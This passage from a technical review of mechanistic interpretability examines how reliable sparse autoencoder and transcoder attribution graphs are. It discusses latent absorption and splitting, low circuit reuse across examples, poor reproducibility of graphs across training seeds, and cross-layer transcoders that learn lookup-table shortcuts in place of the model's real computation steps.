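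Three measurements on the failed prompts would come much closer to an answer:

- whether both main latents are off, or merely weaker than the top latent
- how similar the top latent is to a probe for E
- whether the top latent still affects the answer after its component along the probe direction has been removed.

The last is the test that Chanin and colleagues applied to the "short" latent.

The researchers offered two other explanations. One is that the dictionary contains backup latents, which promote "E" precisely when the main latents do not. A backup latent's encoder row would have to be nearly perpendicular to those of the main latents, or the backup and main latents would tend to switch on and off together. This explanation overlaps with absorption, because an absorbing latent also supplies the feature when the main latent is off. The researchers proposed searching for backups among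 absorbing latents.

The other explanation, which they marked as speculative, is "absorption by attribution". On some words, another latent would promote the answer in place of the main latent, whether or not the main latent was active. They saw no theoretical reason to expect this, because changing only which latent promotes the answer doesn't lower the sparsity penalty.

They also cautioned against treating their results as general laws, because they had tested only one task on limited data. The experiment covered one letter, one layer and one SAE. It is good evidence that a circuit built from average effects can omit the most important latent for a particular word, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere or why.

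### How often the same latents recur

If different latents do the same job on different examples, the circuits for those examples will overlap little. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this overlap on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name in a sentence, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

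Most of their work concerned neurons and larger components, meaning attention heads and whole MLPs, but they repeated it with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. They used one Gemma Scope SAE for each of the model's 26 layers, each with about 16,000 latents and an L0 close to 100. For each of 1,000 examples, they estimated the latents' effects and took the top 10% of the latents that received a score as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The latents that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit, $S$. They called the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers its reuse:

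$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Average reuse across the six tasks was 17.3% for SAE latents and 9.4% for neurons. For components it was between 91% and 100% on every task. Most of the latents' advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. On the logic task and the two sets of science questions, latent reuse was only 2% to 5%. When Li and Subramani required a latent to appear in 75% of the circuits instead of half, reuse did not exceed 8.4% on any task.

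Splitting could produce figures this low much more easily than absorption. Suppose each example's circuit in the 100-word case consisted of one latent. With ten words absorbed, the parent latent would still appear in 90 of the 100 circuits, and reuse would be 90%. If the dictionary instead split the parent into three equal latents, each would appear in fewer than half of the circuits, and reuse would be zero.

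Li and Subramani tested whether splitting was responsible by switching to SAEs with about 65,000 latents for the three tasks with the highest reuse. If splitting were the main cause, reuse should have dropped sharply. It stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. Further splitting therefore seems to matter little over this range, but the test can't rule out splits already present in the smaller SAEs.

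Some of the variation would remain even with a perfect dictionary. A science question about planets should activate different latents from one about plants, and a circuit for adding 47 and 63 should have some nodes that a circuit for adding 12 and 30 lacks. Neurons are part of the model itself, so dictionary training can't distort them, yet their reuse was even lower. Low reuse therefore doesn't directly measure damage from the dictionary. Li and Subramani list absorption, splitting and inconsistent latents among the possible confounds in their results, but did not measure how much each contributed.

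Latents shared across examples can still matter a great deal. When Li and Subramani ablated the shared latents for each task, the model lost all its accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science questions. Ablating the shared latents from a *different* task lowered accuracy on these four tasks by only 26% to 31%. The shared circuits averaged 226 latents, about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which averaged 2,242 neurons, and removing either kind did similar damage.

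Of the exceptions, the name task was most like the "starts with E" failures. In this task, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must end the sentence with the recipient's name. At least half of the circuits shared 256 latents, but ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead ablated each example's own top 10% of latents, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template and that the latents that select the name differ between examples.

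That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Each example's own circuit contained roughly 1,000 to 3,000 latents, and removing that many would probably disrupt the model whatever they represented. The first result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this comparison. A researcher who kept only the most consistent latents would have a circuit of 256 nodes, and the model can answer correctly without them.

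The SAEs also left between 6% (layer 0) and 53% (layer 22) of the variance in the activations unexplained. Li and Subramani held this unexplained part fixed during ablations, so their circuits leave out any information it contained. They had no comparable results for transcoders or for SAE latents in other models.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports more agreement between examples. It traces attribution graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment instead of for the model's next word. The graphs for one concept differed at the periphery from prompt to prompt, but across 100 prompts, the latents that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. This is good evidence of a shared core, though a random latent is a weak baseline in a large dictionary. If a random latent appears in 1% of the graphs, one that appears 21 times as often is still missing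 from 79% of them.

Even small changes in wording can change which latents are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that switch off when an adjective makes a prompt more specific. Absorption predicts such losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries are meant to reduce absorption, did not lose latents at a clearly different rate from other SAEs. The paper therefore treats absorption as an incomplete explanation. It also finds that chance overlap between latents' directions is unlikely to explain the number and pattern of the losses. The latents that switched off had slightly less accurate machine-written explanations than those that stayed on, so some may already have had misleading labels.

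## Comparing circuit graphs from two training seeds

Two dictionaries that share few latents could still describe the same circuit if each latent in one were a simple combination of latents in the other. Li checked this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* by directly comparing graphs from different seeds.

### One model, eight pairs of dictionaries

Li trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with at most 32 active on any token. Six pairs of SAEs started from different seeds. Two more pairs shared their starting weights and differed only in the order of the training data. All eight pairs reconstructed the activations about equally well.

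Each graph covers the step from layer 3 to layer 4 at a single token, with the other tokens held fixed. It is a product of three matrices:

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions of the layer-3 latents, and the rows of $E$ are the encoder rows of the layer-4 latents. $J$ is the Jacobian of the layer-4 activation with respect to the layer-3 activation. A small increase in latent $i$ moves the layer-3 activation along that latent's decoder direction. $J$ converts this movement into the resulting change at layer 4, and $E$ converts that change into a change in each layer-4 latent's encoder score. The entry $W_{ji}$ is therefore the strength of the edge from latent $i$ to latent $j$.

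$J$ is a property of the model and is the same for every seed, so any difference between two graphs comes from the dictionaries. The full matrix of edges between latents has about 268 million entries per token, but an attribution graph shows only the edges between active latents, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them.

Ameisen and colleagues multiply each edge in their graphs by the earlier latent's value. The edges here omit that factor, so a barely active latent counts as much as a strongly active one.

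### Translating one graph into another

Call two of the runs A and B. Li wrote each decoder direction in A as a sum of a few decoder directions from B, with no negative weights, and did the same for the encoder rows:

$$D_A \approx D_B M, \qquad E_A \approx N E_B$$

Each column of $M$ and each row of $N$ is mostly zeros. If both equations are exact, substituting them into the product that defines A's graph leaves B's graph in the middle:

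$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M$$

The theorem means that if we can build A's latents out of B's, we can compute A's graph from B's graph. This works at every token and for dictionaries of different widths, even if no latent in A resembles any single latent in B. In the earlier plane example, the 0° latent in one dictionary is the sum of the 60° and 300° latents in the other. The theorem therefore fits the situation Gerasimov and colleagues describe, in which individual latents change between seeds but the space they cover recurs.

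A second part of the theorem concerns the graphs that researchers actually look at, which contain only active latents. Let $Q$ keep a run's active latents at layer 3 and set the rest to zero, and let $P$ do the same at layer 4. The visible part of the graph is then $V = P\,W\,Q$, and

$$V_A = P_A\,N\,V_B\,M\,Q_A$$

provided that the combinations for A's active latents use only latents that are also active in B.

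The coloured shapes from the section on splitting show what happens when that condition fails. Suppose A has a "blue square" latent where B has two perpendicular latents, "blue" and "square", and that

$$d_{\text{blue square}} = 0.6\,d_{\text{blue}} + 0.8\,d_{\text{square}}$$

Both runs have the same active latent at layer 4. In B, the edge to this latent from "blue" has weight 2, and the edge from "square" has weight 1. The edge from "blue square" in A must then have weight 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If we instead paired "blue square" with only its closest counterpart, "square", we would predict a weight of 0.8.

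Now suppose each layer-3 dictionary keeps only one active latent, its encoder rows equal its decoder directions, and the activation contains 0.8 of "blue" and 0.75 of "square". In A, "blue square" is active with a score of 1.08. In B, "blue" is active and "square" is not, because its score is 0.05 lower. Translating B's visible graph now gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 instead of 2, because it omits the 0.8 that "square" would have contributed.

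### How much of the graph carries over

Li scored each translation $\hat{W}_A$ by the share of the graph's squared size that it reproduced:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert W_A - \hat{W}_A \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert W_A \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over 1,024 tokens that the SAEs were not trained on. A perfect translation scores 1, and predicting no edges scores 0. In the example, predicting 1.2 instead of 2 would score 0.84.

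A search built each combination by adding one vector from B at a time and refitting the weights. It stopped when the combination reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, no further vector helped, or the combination contained 32 vectors. The scores below for different seeds are averages over all 30 source-target pairs of the six seeds.

| Comparison | Different seeds | Same start, different data order |
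|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, sparse combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| A's active latents, using all of B's latents | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A's active latents, using only B's active latents | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Sparse combinations score 0.57, recovering far more of the whole graph than one-to-one matching does. Some of this gain comes from being able to choose up to 32 vectors. When Li rotated B's dictionary at random, which preserves its internal structure but destroys any correspondence with A, sparse combinations still scored 0.13. Most of the 0.57 therefore reflects real agreement between the seeds.

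It is not a very simple kind of agreement, though. On a separate sample, the score was 0.25 with one vector per combination, 0.40 with four and 0.57 with 32, the largest number Li tried, and it was still rising. The exact combinations that the theorem assumes were also rare:

| Vectors needed from the other seed | Layer-3 decoder directions | Layer-4 encoder rows |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 12% |
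| Two to four | 15% | 5% |
| Five to 32 | 36% | 8% |
| Similarity of 0.9 not reached | 29% | 76% |

Only about a third of the decoder directions in one run can be described using a few directions from the other, so a researcher could not translate most nodes by finding two or three counterparts and reading their labels.

The part of the graph between A's active latents transfers much better, with a score of 0.85. A likely reason is that the latents active at a given token are mostly ones that fire often, and Song and colleagues found that these are the most consistent across seeds. But the score depends on all 16,384 of B's latents at each layer, and nearly all of those are inactive and therefore missing from B's attribution graph.

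If we use only the latents that B's graph would show, the score falls to 0.47. Because the score uses squares, the norm of the error is about 73% of the norm of the graph. Of the missing 0.53, imperfect combinations account for 0.15 and the latents that B's graph would leave out account for 0.38. Reaching 0.47 also requires having both dictionaries and fitting the combinations. One-to-one matching, which is probably closer to what someone does when comparing two graphs by eye, scores only 0.36.

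Fixing the starting weights hardly helps. The two runs that differed only in data order scored 0.51, so two laboratories that used the same seed for the starting weights could still get quite different graphs.

### The latents just below the cutoff

To find out which inactive latents mattered, Li added them back to B's graph, starting with those whose encoder scores were closest to the cutoff. Adding the closest tenth recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

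This is the "square" latent's problem on a larger scale. B often has the latents needed to express A's graph, and they respond to the token, but TopK keeps only 32 latents. Small differences between the dictionaries can decide which latents near the cutoff are kept. A latent that narrowly misses the cutoff is absent from the graph, just like one that is irrelevant to the token.

Even latents with a very close counterpart in the other run are not always matched by it at the same token. When a layer-4 latent was active in one run and its counterpart had a decoder similarity of at least 0.9, the counterpart was active at the same token 84% of the time. About one in six such nodes would therefore be missing from the other graph, although both dictionaries had learned nearly the same direction.

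However, "just below the cutoff" is a loose description, because it covers a tenth of the inactive latents, which is about 1,635 at each layer and roughly 50 times the number of active ones. Adding them all raises the score to about 0.75 but increases the number of possible edges from 1,024 to 2.8 million, so researchers who know where the loss lies still don't have a readable graph that avoids it.

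Multiplying each edge by the earlier latent's value might reduce the loss by giving latents near the cutoff less influence on the comparison. These latents are weak in the public Pythia SAEs that Li also measured, where the cutoff was only 6% to 15% of the largest encoder score at the same token. Some loss would remain, because a strongly active latent in A, like "blue square", can depend on a latent that B leaves out.

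### Through two blocks

Circuits usually pass through more than two layers. In a separate test, Li changed the value of one latent at layer 3 and predicted how the latents at layer 5 would change. The effect passes through two blocks, where a block is everything the model computes between one layer's residual stream and the next. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1.

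The usual graph assumes that the same latents stay active after an intervention. Li's corrected graph selects them again, which cuts the median error over one block from 0.739 to 0.121 when a latent is set to zero. Over two blocks, the results depended on what the calculation passed on from layer 4:

| What passes from layer 4 to layer 5 | Median error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Latent changes from the usual graph, decoded | 0.884 |
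| Latent changes from the corrected graph, decoded | 0.999 |
| The true latent changes, decoded | 0.996 |
| Predicted activation change, without using the dictionary | 0.053 |
| The true activation change, without using the dictionary | 0.029 |

The third row is the most informative because the calculation used the exact change in every layer-4 latent, yet its prediction for layer 5 was no better than assuming no change. A single pass through the middle dictionary was enough to ruin the prediction, so the failure was not a gradual build-up of small errors over the two blocks. A calculation that stayed in the model's own activations was accurate to within about 5%.

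The reason is that the calculation leaves out the change in the dictionary's reconstruction error. Take dictionary B from the example, which keeps one active latent, and move the activation from (0.8, 0.75) to (0.75, 0.8), with "blue" first and "square" second. The dictionary's picture changes much more than the activation does:

| | Before | After | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (0.8, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.8) | 0.07 |
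| Reconstruction from the active latent | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 1.13 |
| Reconstruction error | (0, 0.75) | (0.75, 0) | 1.06 |

The changes in the reconstruction and in its error nearly cancel, so if only the reconstruction's change is passed to the next layer, a tiny movement becomes one 16 times as long. The real SAEs showed a similar but milder effect. When an intervention switched latents on or off, the decoded change from those latents was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's entire activation change.

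An error node with a fixed value does not solve this, because the error has to change. Li tested how this affects predictions of the model's output on subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "is" or "are" depending on the subject. After an intervention at layer 3, Li gave the layer-4 latents their exact new values but kept the old reconstruction error. This predicted the change in the model's preference with a mean prediction error of 0.269, worse than the 0.237 from assuming no change. The usual graph's cruder latent values did better, at 0.146. That graph never switches on a new latent, and adding the latents that the corrected graph switched on raised its mean prediction error to 0.247. At least on this task, more accurate predictions of the latents gave less accurate predictions of the model's behaviour.

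The chain result is mainly a reason for caution when tracing a path through successive residual-stream SAEs. A transcoder replaces only the MLP, so an early latent can also affect later layers through the residual stream, bypassing the dictionaries in between. The sudden jumps also depend on the sparsity rule. Latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values in the public TopK SAEs, but only 5% in a public ReLU SAE, where a latent's value shrinks to zero before it switches off. JumpReLU latents jump at their thresholds, so they could have the same problem as TopK latents.

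### Larger models, transcoders and written accounts

The seed comparison covers one step in a very small model. Li's SAEs were also trained on much less data than the public ones, about 200 million activations compared with 8.2 billion tokens. The share of latents that matched between seeds was still rising when training ended, so longer training might make the graphs more similar. Using a larger model might make them less similar, since Paulo and Belrose found fewer shared latents in Llama 3 8B than in Pythia-160M, although their dictionary for Llama was also wider.

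Nobody has repeated the comparison with transcoder graphs, but Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the latents in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of the open model Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. When each transcoder had about 32,000 latents, 9,800 of them had a close match in the other run. With a million latents, only 22,000 did, and these made up 14% of all activations. If that average held at a typical token, about 9 of the 64 active latents would have a close match in the other graph.

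Many of the recurring latents closely followed a single MLP neuron, including 7,600 of the 9,800 at the smallest width. Neurons stay the same whatever the dictionary's seed, so separate training runs can find the same ones. By contrast, in another TopK transcoder, the encoder rows of latents that didn't follow a neuron still had a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values after training.

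This suggests that some parts of a transcoder graph would be more reproducible than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that follow neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the public transcoders they tested. In early layers, the share was at most a third. Late nodes may therefore reappear under a different seed more often than early ones. Even when the latents match, the edges between them may differ.

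Pruning adds another cutoff, which could raise or lower the agreement between graphs from two seeds. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned a single attribution graph with three settings, leaving 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The smallest graph was contained in the other two and kept 78% of the influence on the output, compared with 93% for the largest. If the strongest edges also recur across seeds, a heavily pruned graph could be more reproducible than one would expect from Li's scores. Parekh used the same dictionary for all three graphs, so the results do not test this.

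It is also unclear how often a different graph leads to a different written account. A person given A's graph might write that the model recognises blue squares, but given B's might write that it identifies colour and shape separately, or mention only colour if the "square" latent missed the cutoff. In other cases, two different sets of nodes could easily lead to the same sentence. Li compared numerical edges and did not label the latents.

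In the vision encoders, Li tried to test whether matched latents from different seeds get the same name when their ablation effects are similar, but the available object labels covered too few latents to tell. A direct test for language models would be to trace the same prompts with several seeds, have people describe the graphs without knowing which seed produced each one, and compare the descriptions.

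## Transcoders that skip or add a step

An SAE only has to reconstruct an activation, but a transcoder has to predict an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore also fail by predicting the right output with a method the MLP doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their replacement model might do this. Researchers have shown, using small models whose workings they knew completely, that the sparsity pressure that causes absorption also makes this failure more likely.

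### A latent for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a function that returns the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and no number affected another's output. The transcoder learned almost exactly one latent for each ReLU term.

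Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point, $p$, which has a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The absolute value function has no special case for $p$, but the transcoder learned a latent that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. The three latents that should have handled those positions rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$.

This closely resembles absorption. One specific latent activates on an input in place of three more general ones, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that the effect depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strongly the loss rewarded sparsity.

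The following weights, chosen for illustration, behave in this way on the first three positions:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3), \qquad h_p = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

Latents $h_2$ and $h_3$ follow the same pattern as $h_1$. Each of the three latents writes to its own position, and $h_p$ writes to all three positions.

| Input | True output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
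| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder gives the correct output for the repeated point and for inputs with a single 1. If most numbers are usually zero, the other two inputs are rare and add little to the training loss. An attribution graph for $p$ would have one node and no reconstruction error. The node might be labelled "memorised input", which would be wrong because the original function doesn't memorise any inputs.

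### Jacobian matching

The third row of the table suggests a test. When the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, only the first output should change, but the transcoder changes all three. A Jacobian records this kind of response, with one row per output and one column per input. At $p$, the two Jacobians for the first three positions are

$$J_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

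Olah proposed adding the squared difference between them to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

In the example, the penalty at $p$ is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing full Jacobians for a real MLP would take an enormous amount of compute, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the extra latent disappeared, but the three true latents remained slightly rotated.

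A transcoder can reduce this penalty in an unintended way. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can contribute a large slope to the Jacobian while barely firing, so sparsity hardly suffers. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce those side effects too.

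In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the match on the 18-layer model used for circuit tracing. At the same L0, it appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. Larger dictionaries have more latents available for special cases like $p$, which could explain the decline, but the experiment didn't test this. Transcoders are also limited by L0. Each active latent responds to only one input direction, so a transcoder with 50 active latents can't reproduce an MLP's response to more than 50 directions. This limit is the same at every dictionary size, so it doesn't explain the decline.

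### Two steps become one

In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can write to later layers as well as its own, so it can also leave out a step that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1, and the network has two MLP layers. The four neurons in the first layer compute

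$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ equals 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents in each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second. Eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct outputs for both layers. The other four covered cases where one of the XORs was false.

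A graph built from this CLT would run directly from the inputs to the answer, but the network can't work that way, because it fails when the connection between the first MLP and the second is cut. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data kept both steps, and its second-layer latents read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are meant to merge layers that only add to the same feature. Here the second layer computes something new from intermediate results, but the CLT treats both cases the same way.

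### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained has the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\, a_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is a latent's value, $c$ is a constant, and $W_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. Joining two vectors of length 1 gives one of length $\sqrt{2}$, not 2. The tanh function also levels off, so a latent that is already active costs little more when its decoder grows. With $\lambda$, $c$ and every value set to 1, the costs are:

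| Active latents | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One latent writing to one layer | 0.76 |
| One latent writing to two layers | 0.89 |
| Two latents, each writing to one layer | 1.52 |

When an active latent writes to a second layer, it adds 0.13 to the penalty, about a sixth as much as activating another latent would. TopK counts only active latents, so writing to a second layer doesn't add to the count. Whenever an early latent can predict what a later one would write, the loss favours dropping the later one.

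The shortcut needs more latents. With ten XORs joined by AND, a network of the same design needs 21 neurons, but a lookup table for the true cases needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ latents. With twenty XORs, the table needs about a million. A CLT for a language model can't replace every multi-step computation with a table, but the common cases, which dominate the training loss, would be the easiest to tabulate. The researchers acknowledge that 16 inputs may not be representative.

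### Signs of skipping in language models

If CLTs move computation into early layers, those layers should have more active latents than later ones. A CLT and a set of PLTs were trained on GPT-2 Small with a target of about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the PLTs, the number was similar across layers, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect how hard each layer is to predict.

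In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, with a total of 360 active latents per token that training could distribute freely across layers. The middle layers received the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. The first layers still got more than their reconstruction error would suggest (13.8 in layer 3), and the last layer got only 0.9. A JumpReLU version also peaked in layer 16. The extreme concentration in GPT-2's first layer is therefore not a general property of CLTs, although in both models earlier latents clearly help reconstruct the last layers' outputs.

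The cause is also in some doubt. One reader of the study trained CLTs on Qwen 3 with a penalty that summed the decoder vectors' lengths instead of taking the length of the joined vector, and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. But if the sum is still inside the tanh, this correction removes only part of the discount. In the example above, a second decoder would add 0.20 to the penalty instead of 0.13, still far less than the 0.76 a new latent would add.

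The researchers also traced several dozen prompts through Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT and public PLTs, and added up each layer's positive contributions to the model's top answer. The total grew steadily through the layers with the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT. Some of this difference arises because a graph credits everything a CLT latent writes to the layer where the latent reads. A feature that really persisted from layer 0 to the end would therefore look the same as a shortcut.

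The usual quality scores for graphs wouldn't reveal the problem. The replacement score, for example, measures how much of the input's influence on the output passes only through latents, not error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues raised it from 0.577 to 0.617 by letting the number of active latents vary by layer. The CLT for the XOR network has no reconstruction error, so it would get a perfect 1 even though half of the computation is missing.

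### Two accounts of the word "sell"

The MIT licence, a standard text for open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The researchers asked whether the model had only memorised the text or was also using general knowledge of English.

The PLT graph suggested both. One group of latents promoted all forms of "sell", including "selling" and "sold". Another group fired on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs in that tense. Together they favoured "sell". In this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

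The CLT graph also had latents for "sell", but they connected mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that represented individual tokens or fired on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the sentence and was looking it up.

To test the present-tense latents, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of such verbs, along with 20 control prompts. The latents fired where expected on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. Pushing the latents in the negative direction changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling", with a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the latents' directions affect verb form in text the model can't have memorised. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them for the real licence,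 because pushing along a direction can change the answer even if the model wasn't using it before. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right here and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the PLTs.

One critic replied that the example shows only that a CLT missed a middle-layer latent in one case. The researchers answered that this was their point, since missing such latents lowers the loss, and that they were working on more cases. The loss argument gives a reason to expect skipping elsewhere, but neither it nor a single prompt shows how often skipping happens.

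The same critic asked whether a one-layer account of the XOR network matters if it always gives the right answer. Another critic cared about unfaithful circuits only where they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. Inputs that expose a difference are easy to construct. Four latents of the form $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, one for each true combination, give the correct final answer on all 16 combinations of +1 and −1. But if $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network outputs 1 and these latents output 0. The researchers welcomed the test but didn't accept it as a definition of faithfulness, because two programs can agree on every input while using different methods, such as multiplying by repeated addition and by long multiplication.

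For circuit analysis, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Researchers use circuits to predict both what a model will do with new text and what will happen when they change something inside it. Cutting the link between the two MLPs breaks the XOR network, but the CLT's graph has no such link, so a researcher relying on it would predict no effect. Two methods that give the same output for every input can still respond differently to an intervention partway through.

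### Latents that copy neurons

Nobody knows the true steps in an ordinary language model, but its MLP neurons are real parts of it. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents in 13 public transcoders with individual neurons. They counted a latent as following a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both had a high cosine similarity to that neuron's, usually above 0.6 or 0.7. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the latents followed a neuron, but they accounted for 63.8% of all activations.

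They then used a version of Olah's Jacobian test. In layer 22 of the same model, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Using only the latents that tracked neurons gave the same similarity, while using only the remaining latents gave about 0.05. The test somewhat favours copies of neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. Still, if Olah is right that a feature spread over several neurons produces one large component in the Jacobian, a latent for such a feature should match that component and score higher than the remaining latents did.

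In a transcoder graph, a node that follows a neuron probably shows how the model responds to small changes in its input. For most other nodes, a correct output on the prompt is weak evidence of how the model responds to such changes. Nodes that follow neurons are more common in a graph's late layers than in its early ones, but even these latents copy their neurons incompletely. In layer 22, they typically fired about a third as often as their neurons ranked among the 32 most active, so a missing node doesn't mean that the neuron was inactive.

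Not all the other latents are clearly artefacts. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 87 latents involved in addition in Llama 3.1 8B, and 63 of them closely resembled neurons. Removing those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as products of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 apparently matter when the others are gone, perhaps because the two groups can partly substitute for each other.

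Some latents also give a clearer description than any neuron does. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates one neuron that also responds to "transparent", one for colours in general, and one for similar-sounding words such as "teddy". A transcoder had two latents that fired only on "red", and a weighted mix of four neurons approximated each latent's decoder direction. The latents could accurately summarise what the neurons do together, although the researchers aren't sure that the model represents such concepts.

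Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in two public CLTs, the less a latent resembled a neuron in the layer it read from, the more of its output went to later layers (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). Skipped steps would produce this pattern, but so would the features CLTs were designed to capture, since a feature built up over several layers needn't match a single neuron in the first of those layers.

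These problems don't make SAEs a better starting point. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a model whose design makes the true parts of each MLP output known in advance. A transcoder had 3.8 times lower error than an SAE trained on the same MLP's output, and its directions were on average 52.6% more similar to the true ones. The model is sparse by construction, which probably makes the true parts easier to recover than in an ordinary language model.

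### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah divides complaints about transcoders into those about faithfulness (whether the dictionary captures the mechanisms the model actually uses) and those about simplicity (whether it describes them in the cleanest way). A needlessly complex description makes the model harder to understand, while an unfaithful one can be false. Olah worries more about faithfulness but notes that many complaints involve both.

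Clean splitting, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", makes a description of the model less simple. But splitting can also make the description less faithful to how the model computes. For example, Lindsey and colleagues describe transcoders that represent addition as a table of specific cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Each entry gives the right result, but other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a few simple operations, a structure the table misses.

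It isn't clear how common splitting is in transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that neither splitting nor absorption appears in theirs by default. However, their "absorption" metric measures how often a latent's closest neuron is active when the latent fires, which wouldn't detect a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire when it should. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report splitting in both PLTs and CLTs for a four-layer language model, and less of it when they decomposed the model's weights instead.

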